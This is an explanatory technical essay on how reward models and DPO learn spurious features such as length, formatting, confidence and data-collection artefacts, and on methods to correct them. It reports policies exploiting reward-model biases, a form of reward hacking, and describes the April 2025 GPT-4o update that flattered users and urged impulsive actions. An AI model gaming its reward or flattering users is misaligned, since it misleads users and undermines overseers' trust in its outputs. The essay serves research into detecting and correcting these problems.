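When longer responses win 60% of pairs, a reward model that detects only length gives them a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the model also detects quality, the same 60% win rate can produce a larger length bonus or none.

Suppose that one response in each pair is better and one is longer, and that the reward model can detect both facts. It gives a weight $w_q$ to being better and $w_\ell$ to being longer. Let $p_{\text{long}}$ be how often labellers choose the better response when it is also the longer one, and $p_{\text{short}}$ how often they choose it when it is the shorter one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score gaps match the log-odds of the labellers' choices:

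$$w_q + w_\ell = \ln\frac{p_{\text{long}}}{1-p_{\text{long}}}, \qquad w_q - w_\ell = \ln\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{1-p_{\text{short}}}$$

The weight on length is half the difference between the two log-odds.

In one dataset, the better response is longer in two thirds of the pairs, and labellers choose the better response 80% of the time, whether or not it is longer. The longer response wins 60% of pairs, but $w_\ell$ is zero because quality explains the whole skew. In another dataset, the better response is longer in half of the pairs, and labellers choose it 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter. The longer response again wins 60% of pairs, but $w_\ell$ is now 0.675 because these labellers favour longer responses and the reward model has learned to do the same.

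A reward model that cannot judge quality also becomes biased when trained on the first dataset. Length is then the only clue it has, so the weight on length returns to 0.405, even though the labellers are indifferent to length.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out a more general version in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The theory assumes that this quantity is a weighted sum of fixed features, some of which determine quality while the others are *spurious*. A reward head on top of a frozen network also computes a weighted sum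 of fixed features, so the algebra should carry over to that case.

For each pair, take the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Let $\mu$ be the average of these differences, $\Sigma$ the average of their products, and $\theta$ the change that training makes to the weights. While the score gaps are small, the average gradient of the loss is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta$$

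Training settles where this is zero, so $\Sigma\theta = (2/\beta)\mu$. With one quality feature $q$ and one spurious feature $s$, solving for the weight on the spurious feature gives

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{qq}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{qs}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{qq}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{qs}^2}$$

Moya and colleagues identify two sources of spurious weight in this formula. The first is a mean skew, where chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average, so $\mu_s$ is nonzero. The second is a correlation between the spurious feature and real quality, so $\Sigma_{qs}$ is nonzero. They prove that if either is present, the best-fitting weight on the spurious feature is "generically" nonzero.

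The word "generically" allows for an important exception, which occurs when the skew is exactly what quality alone would produce. The two terms in the numerator have opposite signs, and in this case they cancel. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a weight $w$ on quality and none on the spurious feature, then for small gaps $\mu_q = w\Sigma_{qq}/2$ and $\mu_s = w\Sigma_{qs}/2$, and the numerator is zero. One example is the dataset in which labellers choose the better response 80% of the time at any length. A correlation between length and quality therefore does not by itself make a reward model reward length. A post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, is too general when it presents spurious weight as unavoidable even with unlimited data and labels that match true quality.

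The cancellation requires labellers who ignore the feature, a model that represents quality well, and enough training. Training may often be too short. At the start, all score gaps are close to zero, so the gradient for the spurious weight is $-\beta\mu_s/2$. As Moya and colleagues point out, the model begins to give the feature weight in proportion to its raw skew. Further training can remove this weight as the model learns to use quality, but reward models usually get only one pass through the data, so some of the early weight may remain.

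More data of the same kind does not solve the problem when the best-fitting weight is not zero, because extra pairs only make the estimates of the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ more precise. Moya and colleagues show that part of the resulting error shrinks as the dataset grows and part does not. The part that does not shrink does harm when the link between the spurious feature and quality changes after training.

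Their experiments produce this pattern in models that don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. They trained a small neural network on artificial data and tested it on data where the spurious correlation was reversed. Its accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and the post reports that it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

In another experiment, a small Llama model learned to choose the better of two hotels based on features such as price, distance and star rating. The training data also included irrelevant features, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, that had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's value. The model chose correctly 92% of the time with this correlation intact, 74% without it and 64% with it reversed.

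At a correlation of 0.99, a model gains almost nothing by separating the two kinds of feature. Length and quality are much less correlated in ordinary preference data, so the hotel result shows that the mechanism can operate in a language model but not how strong it is in practice. Moya and colleagues name natural preference data as the next step. As a remedy, they propose adding pairs of equally good responses with random labels.

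### How little biased data is enough

Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced a formatting bias into preference data. They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clear differences in score and deleted those that contained bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the formatting and the rejected one was the same response without it. For each mixture, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in the formatting.

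| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers the version with a list | Prefers the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not tested alone |

The smallest amount of skewed data tested, at most about 100 pairs, shifted the preference for lists by 20 points. When skewed pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, the model preferred bold text nearly nine times out of ten.

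These small percentages can bias the model because only pairs that differ in a feature provide evidence about that feature. The added pairs were 0.7% of the dataset, but after the deletions they were the only pairs that contained a list, and the response with the list won in all of them. The two responses in each pair were otherwise identical, so nothing else could explain the label. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a feature that always wins has no finite best weight. Each increase in the weight lowers the loss a little further, so the weight stops growing only because training ends.

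A natural dataset would usually include pairs in which the list loses, and these would keep the weight on lists lower. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a rare but perfectly consistent pattern can do, and 500 ordinary pairs with a slight skew might not have the same effect. Rare, consistent patterns do arise by accident, for example when one data source always formats its good answers the same way.

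Even with the formatted responses deleted and no biased pairs added, the model still preferred bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a significant remaining bias, but it is 15 more pairs than an even split would give, and some of that difference could be due to chance.

### Traces of how the data were collected

Preference datasets also contain patterns that come from the way their makers recruited people and chose chatbots. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, searched for such patterns by comparing how reward models rank a pair when it was in their training data and when it was not. They call the difference *counterfactual memorization*:

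$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

Suppose reward models trained on a pair give its chosen response a 0.9 probability of winning, and models not trained on it give 0.3. The pair's score is the difference, 0.6, and the models get the pair right only by memorising it. A pair with 0.9 in both cases scores zero, because the models can predict the preference from what they learned on other pairs.

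The team trained reward models with one billion parameters on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. The first dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, who talked with 21 language models. The second, COMMUNITY, has about 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, and the responses at each turn came from the same language model. The team described each response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal. It then tested which of these features, along with the datasets' records about users and models, predicted the memorization scores.

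In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of preference was which language model had written the responses. The reward models never received this information directly and could infer it only from style. They learned to favour the output of certain language models and applied that preference to pairs they had not trained on. When a usually favoured language model had lost such a pair, the reward models were much more likely to choose the wrong response. They did better on exceptions they had trained on, which suggests that they had memorised those pairs.

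Within PRISM, which language model wrote a response is some guide to whether people prefer it, because the reward models generally favoured the same language models as people did. Relying on this clue becomes a problem when a reward model scores a new policy, whose responses may resemble a favoured model's output in style without being any better.

In COMMUNITY, the comparable effect was that the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. The dataset's makers had recruited nearly all of these users in a second wave that aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or in the topics discussed, and classify the effect as an artefact of recruitment.

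The data can't show whether it is one. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the reward models may have done badly because these users want different things from a chatbot and contributed few of the other training pairs. In that case, the differences in their choices would be genuine preferences, and the fault would be that the model represents this group poorly.

On new pairs, the reward models also tended to favour the longer or more complex response, including when the user had preferred the simpler one. They learned such exceptions in the training data mainly by memorising them. In PRISM, an automated search for common features of the most heavily memorised pairs found that the chosen responses were brief, sometimes a single word. The reward models likewise learned to favour responses that complied with a request, and had to memorise the cases in which users preferred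 a refusal.

Verhoeven and colleagues also argue that the reward models use their capacity on the wrong pairs. Training improved the rankings most on pairs where users had a strong preference, whereas a good model would learn general rules for obvious choices and memorise only the difficult ones. For PRISM, this is partly because the training loss took the strength of the preference into account. But the pattern also appeared for COMMUNITY, where the loss did not.

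These results are associations, and the features explained only 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY. The estimates are also noisy because only five training runs leave out any given pair. A smaller set of runs with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. The study measured how reward models rank pairs but did not train policies against them.

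### From the reward model to the policy

A modest weight on length can have a very large effect on a policy. Take a reward model that adds 0.405 to the score of long responses, a starting model that writes long responses half the time, and a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a long response by

$$e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

The optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes long responses 98% of the time, although labellers preferred them in only 60% of pairs. At $\beta = 1$ it would write them 60% of the time, matching the labels. Each halving of $\beta$ squares the odds of a long response. Even if labellers had preferred the longer response in only 55% of pairs, the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would write long responses 88% of the time.

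The drift penalty does little to prevent this, because it is small for a simple habit. Moving from 50% to 98% long responses produces a divergence of about 0.61, which subtracts 0.06 from the reward at $\beta = 0.1$, while the extra length adds about 0.20. Even a policy that wrote only long responses would lose just 0.07 to the penalty. Making the answers more accurate might require much larger changes to the policy, and Zhang and colleagues argue that policies exploit formatting for this reason.

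Training the policy can also cause the change in circumstances that Moya and colleagues warn about. In the original data, long responses may be better on average because good writers had more to say. Once the policy lengthens every response, length no longer separates good responses from bad ones, but the reward model still adds a bonus for length.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) is the classic measurement of this process. Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training would be expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, the *gold* model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

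If $d$ is the square root of the divergence between the policy and its starting model, these curves fit the gold score for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\ln d)$$

The constants depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and optimisation beyond that point lowers the gold score. Optimising against larger proxies, or proxies trained on more data, led to higher gold scores.

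The method measures only the faults that the proxy has and the gold model lacks. The gold model also learned from human comparisons, so if it rewarded length, a policy that became needlessly wordy would appear to improve. True quality could then start to fall earlier than the curves indicate.

*A Long Way to Go* by Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that much of the rise in reward during training came from longer responses. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they still got most of the improvement over the starting model. A language model judged the improvement, and its bias towards long answers may account for some of it. Even so, little of the measured gain required the reward models of that time. Fein and colleagues later found that several newer reward models penalise padding in mathematics.

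More recent experiments have traced a known bias from the reward model to the trained model. Zhang and colleagues used their deliberately biased reward models to label responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, then trained the chatbot on the labelled responses with DPO. The chatbot already used a lot of bold text and many lists, and it used more after training. This happened even with the reward model trained without formatted responses, which had shown almost no preference for lists in the paired tests. Lists may have become more common in that case because they tend to accompany something else that the reward model scored highly. A paired test would not detect such an effect because it holds everything else fixed.

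The training method also affected the bias. A different Llama model, which used less formatting to begin with, was trained with either a single round of DPO or repeated rounds in which the reward model scored new responses from the updated policy. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy was about as biased as one trained in a single round on all 60,000, and two more rounds made it more biased. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that scores new responses throughout training, also produced more formatting than the single round of DPO. As a policy produces more lists, the reward model has more responses with lists to favour, which pushes the policy further toward lists.

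Not every bias in a reward model reaches the policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, which strongly favoured confident wording in tests by Fein and colleagues. After 600 steps, the policy expressed no more confidence than before, and its factual accuracy had not changed. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the responses became shorter, but the policy also became more confident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The reward model's bias towards confidence was presumably present in both runs, but it affected the policy only when the penalty lowered the reward for longer responses. An audit of a reward model can therefore identify biases that a policy might exploit, but not which of them a particular training run will exploit.

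### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in early May.

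According to that explanation, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and new ways to use memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift.

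OpenAI, which trained the model, attributes the behaviour partly to the model's rewards and identifies a skew in the feedback behind one of them. This supports part of the chain from data to policy, but it does not show that a scalar reward model trained on preference pairs was at fault. A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two, and OpenAI did not explain how it converted the ratings into a reward. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also says that another reward signal restrained the behaviour, so the balance between rewards may have mattered as much as the fault in any one of them.

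The checks before release had a weakness similar to that of a gold model with the same bias as its proxy. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but a trial that measures users' approval is poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to seek it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the model.

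## How well do corrections that add no rationales work?

Researchers can shrink a known bias in a scalar reward model without written rationales, and in the main studies this lowered average accuracy on standard test sets by less than one point. The corrections work well on jargon, vagueness, hedging and some length biases, but poorly on sycophancy. However, a correction can lead the policy to exploit a different bias, and most published tests would not detect this.

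### Changing the training pairs

Preference data can teach a reward model a bias because labellers chose responses with a particular feature too often. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response used lists or similar structure, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one response contained jargon. To correct such biases, the team used *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds pairs in which the response with the feature is rejected.

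To correct a bias toward jargon, the team starts with Skywork pairs in which neither response contains any. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response in each pair to add jargon, and the chosen response stays the same. The team then trains the existing reward model further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. Because jargon appears only in the rejected response of each new pair, the Bradley-Terry loss reduces the weight the model gives to jargon.

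Averaged across the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. The original models chose structured responses about as often as people did, and flattering ones slightly less often, so they had no excess preference to remove. The method can't detect this, because the response with the feature loses in every added pair, whether or not people like the feature. Developers would need human votes to decide which features to correct and when to stop. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites for both training and testing, so some of the improvement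 may come from the models recognising how GPT-4o adds jargon or vagueness.

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses with random labels. This method is less likely to overcorrect. If the responses in a tie differ in length, the pair gives the reward model evidence that length doesn't matter. In their formula for the weight on a spurious feature, ties increase $\Sigma_{ss}$ in the denominator and leave the numerator's sign unchanged, so the weight shrinks toward zero but doesn't change sign.

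For example, labellers who choose the better response 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter give length a weight of 0.675. Adding one tie of unequal length for every ordinary pair lowers the best-fitting weight to about 0.25. The difficulty is finding responses that are equally good. If the longer response in each supposed tie is slightly better, the random labels will suppress a genuine preference.

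Another method, RRM, combines prompts with responses written for other prompts. As Lamparth and colleagues describe it, a rule labels the mismatched response as the loser. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question then counts as evidence against rewarding length and formatting alone. The guarantee that RRM removes the influence of such artefacts assumes a particular causal diagram and a labelling rule that is always right. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2026 proposal to debias reward models with *susceptibilities*, which estimate how a model would respond to small changes in the weighting of its training data.

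### Changing the training objective

Developers can also keep the pairs and change what the reward model learns from them. The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score. A method called ODIN instead gives the model two heads and trains them to separate length from quality. Both methods treat the relation between length and reward as linear.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve instead. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small second network then receives only the length of a response and learns to output a value $\hat r$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward $r$. Finally, the reward model trains on its usual loss plus a penalty for correlating with that curve:

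$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = -\,|\rho(r, \hat r)|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. In this last stage, training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve tracks the reward model as it changes. The curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

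The team trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset and tested them on another 5,000. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the label.

| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncorrected | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
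| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fitted curve | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | Uncorrected | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | Fitted curve | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

Zhao and colleagues treat the narrower gap between the last two columns as a sign of success. They argue that the uncorrected models did well on the first group partly by picking the longer response, which was the chosen one in 58% of test pairs.

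But a gap between the two columns doesn't prove bias. Suppose that the better response is longer in two thirds of pairs, and that labellers pick the better one 80% of the time at any length. A reward model that ignores length and always picks the better response would match 89% of the labels where the longer response won, but only 67% of those where the shorter one won, because the second group contains a larger share of labelling mistakes. To close the gap, the model would have to penalise length.

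Some of the seven points that the Qwen model lost on longer chosen responses may therefore come from cases where the longer answer really was better. The change in overall accuracy better measures the correction's overall effect. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Qwen. It rose by 0.9 points for Gemma, which suggests that the uncorrected Gemma model had relied too heavily on length.

The corrected models also chose better responses in a best-of-8 test. GPT-4 compared each selected response with one from the starting model, and a statistical adjustment removed the estimated effect of length on GPT-4's judgments. With Qwen, the length-controlled win rate was 72.6% for the fitted curve, 71.4% for ODIN and 68.3% for the uncorrected model. With Gemma, the figures were 66.7%, 63.5% and 62.9%. The selected responses also shrank from 148 to 125 tokens with Qwen and from 179 to 123 with Gemma. Policies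 trained with DPO on the reward models' labels showed similar improvements. The published win rates have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Their penalty also pools responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss lets a reward model add a different constant to its scores for each prompt, so in principle the model could satisfy the penalty by lowering all its scores on prompts that call for essays, without changing its choice between two responses to the same prompt. The shorter best-of-8 responses suggest that the method did change those choices.

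Causal regularisation penalises a reward model when its scores depend on a feature that should have no causal effect on quality. Someone has to decide which features those are. Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference labels can't identify a feature's direct effect without experiments that change the feature or strong assumptions about how the data arose.

### Correcting a finished reward model

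Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. In their method, *mechanistic reward shaping*, they look for a direction in the hidden state that represents the unwanted feature and remove it before the reward head computes a score.

For length, they feed the reward model correct mathematics solutions in a concise version and a padded one. They average the final hidden states for each version, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, called a *probe*, which they remove from the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ of any new response:

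$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. For a reward head with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})$$

The first bracket is the reward the head gives per unit of the feature, and the second is the amount of the feature in the hidden state. If the head penalises length, the first bracket is negative and the correction adds the lost reward back. The same method can therefore correct a bias for or against length. For the old DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, which gave lower rewards to correct but padded solutions, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

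In the mathematics test, the correction narrowed the gap in accuracy between concise and padded correct answers. A similar probe for hedging made the models prefer a plain answer when they had ranked the options correctly and a hedged one when they had not. The five reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues report that no correction made accuracy significantly worse, but the measured loss of 0.8 points is more informative because their test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the spread between the top five models on the leaderboard.

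The length correction also worked in best-of-64 selection. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between length and reward within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The team had to build new probes for AlpacaEval from similar prompts, because the choice of probe data matters in open-ended tasks. So a developer may need a new probe for each kind of use.

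A single direction can contain useful information as well as bias. Fein and colleagues also tried to make the confidence label a reward model favoured better match its actual accuracy. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. At half strength, it left the Llama model's correlation almost unchanged.

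The method failed on sycophancy. The team couldn't make the models agree less with users' wrong answers without also making them agree less with correct answers or causing some other loss. The direction for agreement seems to overlap with signals that the reward model needs. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier case from outside reward modelling, in which researchers projected texture out of a model's representation. Accuracy fell because the texture direction also contained information about meaning.

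Some methods separate useful and unwanted signals in more elaborate ways. Fein and colleagues cite researchers who found directions with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers removed those directions while fine-tuning a language model, to prevent misaligned behaviour, so their work doesn't show how well the method would correct a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite another method, which debiases reward models through learned representations and has theoretical guarantees. Splitting a single feature, such as length, into a useful part and a spurious part again requires more information than preference labels provide.

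Another approach adjusts the scores instead of the hidden state. One published method estimates the average reward at each response length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, with all prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before.

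Subtracting the pooled average penalizes every long answer for differences between prompts. In best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. For one model, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points. Mechanistic reward shaping did better in these comparisons, though several of its inventors also ran the comparisons.

### How a correction can displace a bias

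A policy guided by the corrected reward model may respond in ways that did not show up in the original test data. Lamparth and colleagues call one such outcome *reward bias substitution*, in which the correction reduces the policy's use of one spurious feature but changes its use of another, without improving the responses. They study a general form of correction that subtracts a feature's estimated contribution from the reward.

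The estimate comes from an *audit set*, a fixed collection of prompts and responses. Let $\Phi$ be a list of measured features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. A linear regression of the reward on these features gives a coefficient for each one, and the correction subtracts the term for the target feature $\phi_i$:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\, r], \qquad r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

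If the researcher repeats the regression on the audit set after the correction, the coefficient for $\phi_i$ is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. This is because the regression splits the reward into one term per feature plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with all of them, and the correction deletes one term. The correction will therefore always pass a test for the bias on the same data.

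The coefficient may be wrong for other data. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, which is roughly the shape that Zhao and colleagues found. An audit set of short responses gives a slope of 0.01. Subtracting 0.01 points per token removes the length bonus among short responses, but a 300-token response then scores 2 points lower than an equally good 100-token response. If a policy writes longer responses than the audit set contains, the corrected reward would be biased against length.

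Even when the slope is right everywhere, the correction can change other features of the policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrate this in a simplified model where features follow a normal distribution. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. The correction removes length from the sum. With each feature's variance set to 1, the average features of the optimal policy change by

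$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

Here $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's responses, and $\rho_{LQ}$ is the correlation between length and quality. If shorter responses tend to sound more confident, a push toward shorter responses also raises confidence. If longer responses tend to be better, the same push lowers quality. For $\beta = 1$, the same correction can have any of these results:

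| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| -0.5 | -0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, but with a new shift in confidence |
| -0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | -0.5 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | -0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model and the same correction. They differ only in the starting model, whose correlations need not match those in the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove this result for any $\beta$ by constructing four starting models that lead to these four kinds of outcome while everything in the audit stays the same. No score computed from the audit set can therefore distinguish between the four cases, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every response in it.

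The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, correlations with length and any combination of these, which includes the headline scores of RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training with the reward model that had the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

The theorem proves that identical audit results can be followed by different outcomes, but not that this happens often. It also relies on the starting model changing while the audit set stays fixed. If a developer draws the audit responses from the actual starting model, they can in principle predict the outcome by giving more weight to high-scoring responses, because the optimal policy has an exact solution. Best-of-N does something similar in practice. The result is therefore a strong argument against relying on a fixed benchmark, but a weaker one against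 careful testing before training.

A second theorem shows that researchers can tell the four outcomes apart if they have data from the policies optimised with and without the correction, a measure of true quality and a list of the spurious features. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in these quantities. In practice, the hard part is measuring true quality and choosing a list that includes the feature the policy will exploit.

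### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The experiment in which a length penalty made a Llama policy more confident and less accurate was Lamparth and colleagues' test for substitution in real training. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward model was Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. With the penalty, the reward was

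$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

The experiments used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares the runs with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) to those with the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$).

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
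| Chance of stating more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU and response length would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty probably caused the changes in both.

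The team's explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, while reward models already favour confident wording. This fits the 0.04 rise in confidence but doesn't fully explain the much larger 15-point drop in accuracy. The penalty may also have led the policy to leave out reasoning it needed to reach the right answer, in which case part of the damage would be overcorrection.

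The penalty was also very strong, subtracting 8 points for every extra 100 tokens at $\lambda = 8$. By comparison, false details had raised this reward model's score by 2.52 points in tests by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, and the model already gave lower scores to padded mathematics solutions. Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed values of $\lambda$ instead of estimating how much the model rewarded length, so the penalty may have replaced a small bias with a large one in the opposite direction. A correction that matched the actual bias might do less harm.

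Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but another result suggests that a length penalty could increase it in some settings. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which the writer described a conflict and readers judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post.

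### Testing the policy as well as the reward model

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to meet their standard for a successful correction. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. One of the two was mechanistic reward shaping, which still improved quality for four of five reward models. Another 12 works reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on policy quality.

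None of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence, one of the features a length correction is most likely to change. The main studies above have similar gaps. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their corrected reward models only on fixed pairs. Zhao and colleagues did test policies, but measured only length and general performance, not confidence or sycophancy. Their better win rates are evidence of an overall improvement, but the policies could still have a new bias.

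Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, then comparing the results with those from the uncorrected model. Researchers should measure true quality as well as, at a minimum, length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, since the outcome depends on the starting model, and report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the rewards, which also affects the policy.

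Researchers can run part of this test with fairly little compute by using best-of-N, which requires no training. A good result would still cover only the features they measured, and a policy might exploit one they left out. For open-ended tasks, researchers also need people or a trusted judge to assess true quality, and the judge may share the reward model's biases.

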